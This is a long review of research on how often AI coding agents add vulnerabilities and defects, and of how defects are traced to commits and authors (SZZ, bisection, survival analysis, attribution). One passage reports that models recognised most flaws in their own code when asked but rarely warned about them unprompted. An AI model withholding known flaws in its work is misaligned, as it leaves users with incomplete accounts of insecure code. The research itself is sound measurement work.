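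The result depends heavily on the scanning tool. Bandit raised 1.3 times as many new warnings on Llama's patches as on the developers', while Semgrep raised 36 times as many (323 against 9). Bandit's low ratio isn't very informative, because its many false alarms would hide a real difference. But the elevenfold figure depends on how the researchers combined and filtered the warnings.

Even when two tools had flagged the same file, many warnings were wrong or irrelevant. The reviewer confirmed 135 of 185 warnings for Llama (73%) and 12 of 17 for the developers (71%), but only 44 of 195 for OpenHands (23%) and 4 of 54 for SWE-agent (7%). Most of the rejected OpenHands warnings were in test files, scripts for reproducing the bug, or packages that the agent had left in the repository. Applying Llama's 73% to SWE-agent without the manual check would have given 39 vulnerabilities instead of four.

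Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the process missed. It discards a real flaw if only one tool flags anything in the file, and scanners are generally poor at detecting missing code, such as an absent permission check. If the process misses the same share of flaws in everyone's code, the ratios still hold, but the absolute numbers are too low.

Undetected vulnerabilities can change the result of the break-even rule. SWE-agent resolved 33.8% of the test issues, or about 776, and added four confirmed vulnerabilities, so $p/q$ is about 194. In the earlier example of expected losses, a vulnerability caused 100 times the loss of an ordinary defect, so with those weights SWE-agent's patches did more good than harm. But if the process detected only 40% of the vulnerabilities, the true number was 10, $p/q$ falls to about 78, and the patches did net harm. Neither calculation subtracts any ordinary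 behaviour the patches broke.

The comparison with developers is also uneven. The developers' patches are the final versions their projects merged, often after review, while no human reviewed the models' patches. The models' totals also include patches that failed to fix the issue, many of which a maintainer would have rejected.

### Vulnerabilities that spread through a project

Agents read existing code to learn a project's conventions, and that code may be insecure. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents write the same kind of flaw into new code. They kept the task fixed and changed only the security of the surrounding code.

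The first experiment had 96 tasks, with 24 web applications in each of four programming frameworks. The agent had to write a new application in a repository that held up to five finished ones. It didn't need these for the task, and the researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each. They then tested the new application's features and attacked it with known exploits.

The share of applications that worked and resisted the attacks was on average 3.4 percentage points lower with insecure neighbours than with no neighbours, and 4.4 points higher with secure neighbours. The 7.8-point gap between secure and insecure neighbours is an average over GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had the widest gap, at 12.5 points.

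The second experiment used 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects. Sun and colleagues removed a piece of code where the project had once had a memory-safety flaw, and asked the agent to write the missing code. In one task of each pair, similar code elsewhere in the project was mostly or entirely secure, and in the other it was mostly or entirely insecure. The agent's code passed if it compiled and the original exploit didn't crash it.

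Here all five models did worse when the surrounding code was insecure, by an average of 35.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 91% to 42%. In one task, a similar file contained a bounds check, which stops a program from reading or writing outside the memory set aside for it. Sol included a check in its own code when that file had one, but not when the researchers had removed it.

The 35.4 points can't be split into harm from bad examples and help from good ones, because these tasks make no sense without surrounding code. The gap may be larger because the agent had to read the project to fill in the missing code, while it could ignore the neighbouring web applications. The tasks are also a special case, since the researchers looked for places with similar code elsewhere, though such places don't seem to be unusual. Of 804 known vulnerabilities that developers had fixed within a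 single function, 253 had at least one candidate for similar code in the same project.

Agents mostly reproduced the same types of flaw that were in nearby code. Nearby code with vulnerabilities that couldn't apply to the new application made little consistent difference, so agents seem to copy particular patterns rather than become less careful in general.

Telling agents to follow the project's style widened the C and C++ gap for all five models. Warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed it, as did a general reminder about security, but gaps of 11 to 32 points remained. In the web tasks, agents benefited less from secure neighbouring code when given the warning than when told to follow the existing style.

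The models often found the flaws in their own code when asked, but rarely mentioned them otherwise. The researchers took vulnerable C and C++ code by three of the models and asked each model whether the code it had just written contained any bugs. On average, the models identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. Without being asked, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a warning in 11.8% of its vulnerable implementations, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three models in none. The researchers asked only about code they knew to be vulnerable, so they did not measure a false-alarm rate. A model that reported many suspected bugs in every function could also score high on this test.

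### What one repair is worth

If agents copy an existing flaw, repairing it prevents later flaws as well. Counting only the first round of copies, the number of flaws that one repair removes or prevents is roughly

$$V = 1 + (1 - c)\,r\,m$$

where:

- $r$ is how much the existing flaw raises the chance that an agent adds a similar one to related code.
- $m$ is the number of related pieces of code that agents will write before somebody would otherwise have fixed the flaw.
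- $c$ is the share of copied flaws that reviewers catch.

Suppose agents will write three related pieces of code. With the C and C++ gap, $r$ is 0.354, and the repair is worth about 2.1 flaws without review, or about 1.5 if reviewers catch half of the copies. With the 7.8-point gap from the web tasks and no review, it is worth 1.2.

These values may be too high where a project has the same flaw in many places, because repairing one leaves the agent others to copy. Over long periods they may be too low, because each copy can become an example for further copies, but Sun and colleagues tested only a single step, so this long-run effect is a guess.

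The multiplier applies to harm as well as benefit, so a vulnerability that an agent adds to a part of the project where much more work is coming also counts as more than one. This supports the researchers' recommendation to repair known flaws before giving agents new tasks nearby. If a patch stops an exploit in one place but leaves the faulty code in another, agents can still copy that code.

People also copy insecure code, and the study had no human comparison group. If developers working in the same code would have copied the flaw just as often, the copying adds nothing to the agent's net effect. Repairing the original flaw would still count for more than one fix, because it would also prevent later copies.

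### Working code and secure code

Several benchmarks measure how often models write code that is both functional and secure. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a July study in which Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models on 200 tasks. The models' code worked 83% to 95% of the time, but it both worked and avoided the flaw being tested only 24% to 36% of the time.

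Checkmarx, a company that sells protection against insecure code, funded the study but says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, obtained even lower scores from six newer agents. They built 450 tasks, three for each of 150 real vulnerabilities, in which the agent had to write a function, a whole file, or a larger part of the project. The agents' code worked on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but it was both functional and secure on only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 did best. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose model was one of the six and also helped to write the tests, although it ranked in the middle.

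One task was to rebuild a file that imports archives of settings. Kimi-K3 wrote the file and 33 checks of its own, and its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it read the settings with a function that will create any kind of object specified in the uploaded text, which an attacker can exploit. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted version of the same function, so their code did not have this vulnerability.

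Agents did best on memory safety, where 34.3% of attempts were both functional and secure, and worst on information exposure, at 0.7%. A bounds check is part of writing the code properly, but deciding which data to withhold requires knowing who will use the program, and the instructions didn't include that. Blaming the agent for all of these failures seems a little harsh, since a human with the same instructions and nobody to ask might have done no better.

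When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, with almost no loss of functionality. Two other models gained about 16 points each, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained one point. In Kabanov's study, a similar reminder added only 1 to 8 points on tasks in real repositories. Making the model list possible threats before coding raised scores to 43–49%, and a security review afterwards raised them to 47–56% but used four to five times as much compute.

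That final review helped surprisingly little, given that models recognised 69.9% of their own flaws in the propagation study. Memory-safety flaws may be easier to recognise than most, and the list of threats may already have removed the easy cases. A model can also recognise a flaw but fail to repair it without breaking something else.

Veracode (2026), which sells tools for finding security flaws, reports much higher scores. In its October round, models wrote secure code on 62% of tasks on average, up from 56% previously. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place at 73%, above the previous record of 68%. These scores aren't comparable with the others, partly because Veracode checks functionality separately, and *LLMs Are Getting Smarter but Not Safer (2026)* describes that check as testing whether the code compiles.

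The October gain was also narrow. Nearly all of it came from one of the four types of flaw tested, log injection, in which an attacker forges entries in a program's records. In *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, Vonk (2026) reports that models passed 87.4% of the tasks on cryptography and 83.7% of those on SQL injection, nearly the same as in July. On cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser, they passed 18%, up from 15%.

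### Why these rates are not net effects

The breakdown shows how much an average depends on the choice of tasks. The same models would have had a pass rate of 84% if Veracode had tested only SQL injection, or 18% if it had tested only cross-site scripting. A company couldn't use either figure to predict how many vulnerabilities a month of ordinary work would add, because neither flaw is possible in most code changes.

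Wu and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases. For the public vulnerabilities, they favoured large projects and flaws whose repairs had touched many files and lines. The patches in the SWE-bench study were for ordinary issues, and GPT-5.4 nano added a confirmed vulnerability on only 3 of 2,294. Part of the difference in results comes from detection, since an exploit written for a particular flaw will catch it far more reliably than a general scanner. But much of it is probably because ordinary issues seldom give a model an opportunity to add a vulnerability.

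These benchmarks also lack a useful human score. Wu and colleagues' tasks all come from cases where somebody wrote insecure code, and the security tests must fail on that code, so the original developers would score zero. An agent that scores 25% beats them only because the benchmark leaves out all the code that developers got right the first time.

Testing agents on old vulnerabilities can also make them look worse than they would on new work. When the researchers reviewed failed attempts, they found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. This lowers their scores, although memorisation usually raises benchmark scores.

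Suppose 20 of every 1,000 changes a team makes touch code where a serious flaw is easy to write. If an agent gets 75% of those wrong, it adds 15 vulnerabilities. If developers would have got 60% wrong, they would have added 12, so the agent's net effect is three more vulnerabilities. If reviewers catch half of the flaws in both cases, the net effect falls to 1.5 more. If developers would have got 80% wrong, the agent makes the software safer. A benchmark measures only the 75%, but the net effect depends just as much on the other numbers.

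## How a defect is traced to the change and the author that caused it

To find out how often agents and developers add defects in real projects, researchers usually start from a fix and look for the commit that introduced the defect. They then try to establish whether a person or an agent wrote that commit. Both steps go wrong often enough to reverse a comparison between agents and humans.

### The SZZ algorithm

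Most studies trace defects with SZZ, which Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005, or with one of its many variants. Suppose a small online shop has this history:

| Date | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Ana | Writes a function that adds up an order |
| 10 April | An agent | Adds a 10% discount if the total is more than 100 |
| 20 May | A customer | Reports that an order of exactly 100 got no discount |
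| 22 May | Ben | Rewrites the message printed under the total |
| 1 June | Ana | Changes "more than 100" to "100 or more", and corrects a typo in Ben's message |

SZZ then takes four steps:

1. Find the repair. Ana's commit of 1 June mentions the number of the customer's report, so it counts as a bug fix.
2. List the old lines that the repair removed or changed. There are two, the discount rule and the message.
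3. Ask version control who last touched each line before the repair. In Git, the command for this is `git blame`. It returns the agent's commit for the discount rule and Ben's for the message.
4. Discard any commit that came too late to have caused the bug. Ben's commit came two days after the customer's report, so it drops out.

Only the agent's commit is left, which is the right answer. (The original algorithm keeps a late commit in some cases, for example if it looks like a failed first attempt at the repair.)

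Identifying which commits fix bugs is itself error-prone. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which half of the commits that SZZ treated as bug fixes were not, because developers had filed other requests as bugs. SZZ also missed about a fifth of the real fixes. Lyu and colleagues avoided this problem by using the "Fixes" tags in the Linux kernel, which gave them 76,046 fixes, each paired with the commit that a developer had identified as the cause. All six versions of SZZ did fairly badly on these pairs.

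### Where the tracing goes wrong

Suppose Ben had run a formatting tool on 2 May that changed the spacing in the discount rule. `git blame` would return Ben's commit, and the date filter would keep it because it came before the customer's report. The agent's bug would be counted as a human one. Later variants of SZZ skip changes to formatting and comments, and some can also skip refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), though mostly in Java.

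Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSZZ*, measured how often `git blame` leads to the right place. They used 2,102 repairs from Linux, Apache and other projects, for which the developers' own records identify the commits responsible:

| Where the bug-introducing commit was | Share |
|---|---|
| Among the commits that `git blame` returned | 57.2% |
| Earlier in the history than those commits | 10.3% |
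| Between those commits and the repair | 17.7% |
| Nowhere to start, because the repair removed no lines | 14.1% |
| On a parallel branch | 0.7% |

The commit that caused a defect can be newer than the ones `git blame` returns, for example when a configuration change exposes an old fault elsewhere in the code. In 36.6% of the cases where `git blame` found the right commit, it also returned others. It returned only the right commit in about 36% of all cases.

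Repairs that only add lines are a particular problem for measuring safety, because many vulnerabilities are missing checks. If the shop's program crashes on an empty order, the repair adds a check for empty orders and removes nothing, so SZZ has no line to trace. In Lyu and colleagues' Linux data, 17.5% of repairs only added lines.

In more than 13% of the Linux cases, the repair and the commit that caused the bug had no file in common. In one case, a developer changed a constant that several files used, so each of those files needed a unit conversion. The developer forgot one file, and somebody later added the conversion there. Tracing changes within the repaired file would not have led back to the change in the constant.

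Some bugs have no bug-introducing commit. The search engine Elasticsearch could download plugins from GitHub until GitHub changed its interface, about seven months after the developers wrote the download code. The fix changed lines that were correct when written, so SZZ would wrongly flag the commit that introduced them. Rodríguez-Pérez, Robles and colleagues examined 116 bugs by hand in *How Bugs Are Born* and found that outside changes, such as new requirements or a different operating system, accounted for 9% of those in Elasticsearch and 21% of those in Nova, a cloud-computing program.

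SZZ does worst on bugs that affect qualities such as speed and security rather than the program's basic functions. Developers often fix these bugs in a different place from where they arose. In *An empirical study on the use of SZZ*, Quach, Lamothe and colleagues (2021) ran a common variant on 132 such fixes. It flagged 376 commits, of which only 79 (21%) had introduced the bug.

A flaw in ksmbd, the Linux kernel's file-sharing service, shows one reason SZZ can trace a defect to the wrong commit. The repair tightened an existing check to reject password data below a minimum length. SZZ traces the old version of the check, but the dangerous code was further on, where the program used the length. *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that works out which value a repair corrects,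 follows that value to the code that uses it, and traces that code instead. On 783 vulnerabilities that the researchers had labelled by hand, the tool found more of the commits that introduced the flaws than V-SZZ, the best earlier tool, did. The researchers also used it to find 16 errors in the US National Vulnerability Database's lists of affected versions, all of which the database's staff confirmed.

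### Running a test on old versions

Bisection finds the change by running past versions of the program. A developer needs a test that fails on the current version and passes on an older one. The developer runs the test on the version halfway between the two to learn which half of the history contains the change, then repeats this on that half. Each run halves the range, so searching 1,000 commits takes about 10 runs and a million takes about 20.

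The result of bisection isn't affected by reformatting, or by a repair that only adds lines or touches a different file. The main difficulty is getting old versions to build and run, since they may need libraries or compilers that are hard to find. That makes bisection impractical for a study of thousands of bugs in hundreds of projects.

Bisection also requires that the behaviour once worked. In the shop, a test that an order of exactly 100 gets a discount would fail on Ana's first version too, because that version had no discounts. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues deal with this by imagining a "perfect test" that could run on any version and correctly show whether it had the bug. Real tests are not this reliable. A test of the Elasticsearch plugin download would fail today on every version that contained the original code, because all of them would now contact GitHub's new interface. Bisection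 would therefore flag the commit that added the code, as SZZ does.

When a commit exposes an older fault, bisection identifies that commit, because the program first fails there. This suits a measure of safety, which should count exposed defects, but a researcher who wants to know who wrote the faulty line would need to search earlier commits.

### How accurate current tools are

Researchers measure these tools with three numbers:

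$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{all flags}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{all bug-introducing commits}}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Low precision means the tool flags many commits that did not introduce a defect, and low recall means it misses many that did. $F_1$ is high only if both are high. A tool that flagged every commit in a project would have perfect recall, but its precision and $F_1$ would be close to zero.

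Tools that use a language model have improved a lot in the past year. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, first built an agent that did a kind of bisection by reading old versions instead of running them. They then found that it did slightly better, at half the cost, if it skipped the bisection and searched the history directly. The resulting tool, Simple-SZZ-Agent, collects every past commit to the files that the repair changed and searches those commits for short pieces of text. In one case, the repair replaced a call to `fsleep`, which the kernel must not use in that context. The agent searched for "fsleep" and found the commit that had added the call. This also works for some repairs that only add lines, because the agent can search for the name of a function that the new lines protect.

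In *AGENTSZZ*, Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave a smaller, cheaper model five tools for searching a project's history. For repairs that only added lines, AgentSZZ found 64% of the responsible Linux commits, compared with 40% for LLM4SZZ, the best method of 2025. For bugs that began in a different file, the figures were 43% and 16%.

Hinrichs, Iannone and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Roots*, tested 12 older techniques, none of which uses a language model, on vulnerabilities in Java projects. Here are the main results of the three studies:

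| Test | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 recent Linux repairs | Original SZZ | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| | LLM4SZZ | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| | Simple-SZZ-Agent, best set-up | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1,500 older Linux repairs | Original SZZ | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| | LLM4SZZ | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| | AgentSZZ | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 100 Java vulnerabilities | Best of 12 older techniques | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

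The score of 0.86 is probably a little too high. It is the best score from eight combinations of model and agent software that Risse and Böhme tried on the same 100 repairs, and the others scored between 0.74 and 0.83. With 100 repairs, chance could move a score by about seven points in either direction. But the improvement is real, because even the worst combination beat LLM4SZZ by 12 points.

Linux may also be an unusually easy case, since its developers tend to explain their repairs carefully. When Risse and Böhme hid the repair's commit message from their first agent, its score fell from 0.81 to 0.73. Simple-SZZ-Agent scored 0.75 on Java projects from GitHub and 0.65 on Apache projects. A tool for measuring agents' defects would have to work on many kinds of projects, including many whose commit messages explain little, such as "fix bug".

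AgentSZZ's instructions tell the model not to flag a commit that only exposes an existing bug, so a safety study that used it would have to count exposed defects some other way. The model is also overconfident, having rated its confidence as high in 40 of 50 sampled wrong answers.

The Java results depend heavily on the choice of test cases. The 12 techniques did much better on an existing set of 70 vulnerabilities, where the best precision was 0.60, than on the 100 that Hinrichs and colleagues chose at random from the same source. The existing set excluded repairs that removed no lines or more than five, a filter the random sample didn't use. One repair in the random sample deleted more than 600 lines, and the original SZZ flagged 12 commits for it, one of them correctly.

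Experts don't always agree on which commits caused a vulnerability either. The older set's labels list several contributing commits for more than half of the vulnerabilities, and seven for one of them. Hinrichs and colleagues' labels list exactly one for every vulnerability. If a person and an agent each contributed to a flaw, the older set's method divides the responsibility between them, while Hinrichs and colleagues' method assigns all of it to one.

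### Correcting the counts

As with scanner warnings, a study can correct its count for false alarms and missed defects if it knows the tool's precision and recall:

$$\text{true count} \approx \frac{\text{flagged count} \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

The correction can reverse a result. Suppose SZZ flags 40 of every 1,000 agent commits and 50 of every 1,000 human ones, so agents look 20% safer. Precision is the same for both groups, but SZZ misses more of the agents' defects:

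| | Flagged per 1,000 | Precision | Recall | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 40 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60 |
| Humans | 50 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50 |

The agents actually introduced 20% more defects than the humans. With these flagged counts and equal precision, the raw comparison ranks the two groups incorrectly whenever recall for agents is below 0.48, which is 80% of recall for humans.

A gap that large is quite possible. If agents' mistakes are more often missing checks, the fixes will more often add lines without removing any, and SZZ will miss more of those mistakes. The accuracy studies above can't rule this out because they report one rate for all authors. A fair comparison needs separate rates for agents and humans. Precision is fairly easy to estimate by checking a sample of flagged commits from each group. Recall is harder because it requires a set of bugs whose origins are already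 known.

Hinrichs and colleagues' data show how badly raw counts can mislead. Their 100 vulnerabilities had one responsible commit each, but the techniques flagged anywhere from 0.38 to 19.37 commits per vulnerability:

| Technique | Flagged per vulnerability | Precision | Recall | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-SZZ | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Original SZZ | 1.77 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
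| DJ-SZZ | 19.37 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.95 |

The corrected counts are bound to be nearly right, because the precision and recall were measured on the same vulnerabilities. With rates from a different set of bugs, the corrected count can be badly wrong. On the older set, L-SZZ had a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.47. Using those rates here would give a corrected count of 0.49 times the true number.

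The formula also assumes that the study pooled all its flags before calculating the rates, as Lyu, Shi and colleagues did. Risse and Böhme calculated precision and recall for each repair and then averaged them, so the correction is only approximate with their figures.

If no good accuracy rates exist, a study can at least report a range. *An Empirical Study on Android-related Vulnerabilities* (2017) does this for the age of a vulnerability when SZZ flags several commits, using the newest commit for the minimum and the oldest for the maximum. For authorship, a low estimate would count a defect against the agent only if the agent wrote every flagged commit, and a high estimate would count it if the agent wrote any of them.

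### Defects that have not surfaced yet

SZZ starts from repairs, so it can't trace a defect that nobody has repaired. This favours whichever group has the newer code, which is nearly always the agents. Suppose agents and humans both introduce 100 defects per 1,000 commits, and people find and repair half of the remaining defects each year. If the human commits are four years old, people will have repaired 94 of their defects. If the agent commits are six months old, people will have repaired only 29. The agents look three times safer, although both groups introduce defects at the same rate.

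The simplest remedy is to follow every commit for the same length of time, such as six months. This is fair to both groups, but it discards a lot of data and misses defects that surface later.

Survival analysis makes better use of the data. Medical researchers developed it for trials in which patients join at different times, so researchers have followed some for years and others for weeks. For each stage of follow-up, it uses only the patients, or commits, that researchers could observe then.

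Say an agent made 500 commits a year ago and another 500 six months ago. Within six months of being made, 50 of the 1,000 commits are found to have a defect, so 95% get through the first six months. Only the older 500 have a second six months to observe. Of these, 475 had no known defect after the first six months, and 19 of the 475 are found to have one in the second, so 96% get through that period. The chance of getting through a full year is 0.95 × 0.96, or 91.2%, so about 8.8% of commits are found to have a defect within a year. Dividing the 69 known defects by 1,000 commits would give 6.9%.

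This calculation, the Kaplan–Meier method, assumes that newer commits will behave like older ones. That may be wrong if the agent has improved or its users have started giving it harder work. The method also needs the date of the bug-introducing commit, so tracing errors carry over into its results.

Comparing commits of the same age can still be biased. People now have AI tools to help find bugs, so a commit from 2026 probably gets more scrutiny in its first year than one from 2021 did. That would make agents look worse against an older human baseline. Comparing commits from the same months and the same projects mostly avoids this.

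No method can measure what happens after the longest follow-up period ends. Claude Code's first public commits date from March 2025, so even the oldest have been in use for less than two years. GitHub's rough estimate is that a vulnerability typically goes undisclosed for about four years.

### Who wrote the commit

Once a study has found the commit, it has to decide whether an agent wrote it. Khosravani and Mockus searched a collection of more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace:

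| Trace | Example | Share of matches that were genuine |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has its own account | OpenHands | 100% |
| The commit message contains a signature | "Generated by Replit" | 75% in 2025 data, 91% in 2026 data |
| The developer's name has a tag added to it | "(aider)" | 79% in 2025 data, 87% in 2026 data |
| The project contains a settings file for the agent | GitHub Copilot, Cursor | 92% |

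The percentages come from 495 matches checked by hand. Some searches picked up people named Claude. A settings file shows that someone set the project up for an agent, but not which commits the agent wrote. Copilot's file appeared in 92,276 projects in the December 2024 data, but fewer than 0.5% of commits carried any mark of Copilot.

Relying on one kind of trace can miss nearly all of an agent's commits. Searching for Claude Code's own account finds few of its commits because most of them carry a developer's name and mention Claude only in the message. Only four projects had an Aider settings file, but 355 developers had added Aider's tag to their names, on 25,215 commits. All four kinds of trace together give only a minimum count, since nobody knows how many agent commits have no trace.

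Researchers can also look for agents in pull requests, but they find an almost entirely different population there:

| Agent | Pull requests | Commits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The search of commits identified only 37 of the 84,704 repositories with Codex pull requests. Codex usually works through pull requests, and many projects combine the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it, which erases the agent's name. Claude Code usually commits directly. The pull requests come from a separate dataset that ends in July 2025, while the commits run to late 2025, but the difference in dates can't explain a gap this large.

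So a study of pull requests mostly covers Codex, and a study of commits mostly covers Copilot and Claude Code. The type of work also differs. Of Devin's classified pull requests, 45% added features and 27% fixed bugs, compared with 21% and 46% of its commits. Two studies could therefore report different defect rates for the same agent because one examined pull requests and the other examined commits.

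Errors in tracing a defect to a commit compound with errors in identifying who wrote the commit. Suppose agents introduced 100 defects that people later repaired. If SZZ finds the right commit for 70 of them, and half of those commits are marked as agent-written, the study attributes 35 defects to agents and 35 to humans, and misses the other 30. Trackers such as Vibe Security Radar, which attributes published vulnerabilities to AI tools, have the same problem.

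Khosravani and Mockus compared defects in agent and human commits using a version of SZZ that looks at the previous commit to a repaired file. But 15% to 46% of the later commits were missing from the archive, so the previous commit on record was often not the real one. They call this comparison the weakest of their evidence on quality.

Unmarked agent commits also end up in the "human" group and distort the baseline. Let $a$ be the defect rate of agent commits, $h$ the rate of human ones, and $u$ the share of the "human" group that agents really wrote. If marked and unmarked agent commits are equally good, the measured difference is

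$$a - \big[(1-u)\,h + u\,a\big] = (1-u)(a-h)$$

The measured difference is always smaller than the real one. If agents introduce 60 defects per 1,000 commits and humans 50, but agents wrote 40% of the commits labeled "human", the human rate appears to be 54 and the difference shrinks from 10 to 6. The study therefore understates how much worse or better agents are than humans. Because most developers now use agents at work, $u$ could be large, and a study that finds no difference may have compared agents mostly with other agents.

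The distortion can be worse if the unmarked commits differ in quality from the marked ones. Developers who hide or forget to mention an agent's help may also check its work less carefully. If their unmarked commits have 80 defects per 1,000, the "human" rate in this example becomes 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 80, or 62. Humans would then appear slightly worse than agents, although their own code is better.

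One way to avoid this problem is to use human commits from before agents existed, followed for the same length of time, but those commits got less scrutiny and may come from easier stages of a project. Another is to remove every project with an agent's settings file from the human group. This lowers $u$, but it misses developers who use an agent without leaving a file, and the remaining projects may be unusual in other ways. If both baselines give the same result, unmarked agent code is less likely to explain it.

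## Repository studies comparing agent and human changes

Several studies have compared agent and human changes in real projects, and their results conflict. Agents look safer than people in some, about the same in others and worse in a few. In one of these few, *Who Finishes the Job?*, merged agent pull requests needed follow-up fixes 1.62 times as often as human ones. The studies also measure harm differently. Some trace bug fixes back to earlier changes, while others count reverts, later edits or scanner warnings.

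### Bug fixes traced to earlier changes

Khosravani and Mockus measured the share of bug fixes made by people where an agent had made the previous change to the same file. They divided that by the agent's share of all commits in the project. If agents and people introduced bugs equally often, we might expect a ratio of about 1. The ratios were 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. In a project where Claude Code made 30% of the commits, it would have made the previous change before about 10% of the bug fixes made by people.

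Khosravani and Mockus treat this as evidence that agents don't introduce more defects than people. However, the ratio leaves out every defect that an agent repaired. Suppose an agent makes 200 of a project's 1,000 commits, people make the rest, and each introduces one defect per 10 commits. The agent then introduces 20 defects and people introduce 80. If people fix 64 of their own defects and 6 of the agent's, and the agent fixes the rest, then 6 of the 70 fixes made by people (8.6%) repair the agent's mistakes. Dividing that 8.6% by the agent's 20% share of commits gives a ratio of 0.43, even though the defect rates are equal.

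When an agent makes only a small share of the commits, the ratio is roughly

$$R \approx \frac{d_a}{d_h} \times \frac{f_a}{f_h}$$

where:

- $d_a$ and $d_h$ are the defect rates of agent and human commits.
- $f_a$ and $f_h$ are the shares of agent and human defects that people fix.

Claude Code's 0.33 is therefore consistent with equal defect rates if people fix its defects a third as often as their own. It is unclear whether they do. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab describe two conflicting studies in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026). Sawada and colleagues found that people do about 83% of the maintenance on files created by agents, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that most follow-up fixes to agents' pull requests come from the same agent. If people fix 83% of agents' defects and nearly all of their own, the omission would lower the ratio only to about 0.8. If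 they fix fewer than half of agents' defects, the omission could explain most of the gap.

*Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026) offers some support for the lower figure. Agents link to other agent pull requests mainly to fix or correct something, while people link to them mainly to build on them. But agents created only about 4% of the links. Bug fixes are also mentioned in 55.4% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 41.8% of human commits in the same projects. Some of those fixes are presumably to Claude Code's own code.

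The ratio is also misleading because people often make several commits in a row to the same file. If a developer works on one part of a project while an agent works on another, nearly all the developer's fixes will follow the developer's own commits, however many bugs the agent introduces. A better baseline would be how often an agent's commit comes just before a human commit that doesn't fix a bug.

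Khosravani and Mockus checked their file-based method against line-by-line tracing on 357 pairs of fixes and files, and the two agreed 99% of the time on whether an agent or a person was responsible. But line-by-line tracing attributed only about four cases to an agent, so a method that always chose a person would also have agreed 99% of the time.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, made a better-matched comparison of 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones from the same Python projects. For each project, they divided the time between the first and last agent pull request into quarters and sampled the same number of pull requests from both groups in each quarter. They then used SZZ to trace bug fixes, whether or not a person made them, back to the pull requests that had introduced the bugs.

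A smaller share of agent pull requests than of human ones introduced a bug in all four quarters. The effect sizes in the study put an upper limit on each gap:

| Quarter of the project's agent use | Largest possible gap in agents' favour | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 points | 0.560 |
| Second | 6.0 points | 0.110 |
| Third | 4.1 points | 0.175 |
| Fourth | 6.8 points | 0.021 |

The gaps reach these limits only if about half of all pull requests introduced a bug. If 10% did, the fourth-quarter gap would be about 4 points.

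Only the fourth quarter's difference is statistically significant on its own. But agents did better in all four quarters, and combining the four tests gives stronger evidence, with a p-value of roughly 0.005. The combined p-value assumes that the pull requests are independent, which is doubtful when many come from the same project. The version of SZZ used also had a precision of only 0.39 in an earlier test, and wrong flags spread across both groups would make any real difference look smaller.

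Agents' pull requests also introduced fewer bugs over time, with the sharpest drop between the second and third quarters. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that developers got better at checking agents' work or that the agents improved. But people had less time to find bugs in the later pull requests, which could also explain the decline. The comparison with humans avoids this problem because both groups' pull requests come from the same quarters.

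### Reverts

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan looked for reverts in the 90 days after each merge:

| Author | Merged pull requests | Followed by a revert |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| Humans | About 3,000 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differ significantly from humans. The agents' combined rate is 7.7%, well below the human rate, but this is because Codex made three quarters of their pull requests. Without Codex, the agents' rate is 13.0%, slightly above the human rate.

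Khosravani and Mockus report far lower rates in their census of commits. Developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. The figures were 0.17% and 0.90% for Aider, and 1.38% and 1.03% for OpenHands, the only one of the three agents whose commits were reverted more often than human commits.

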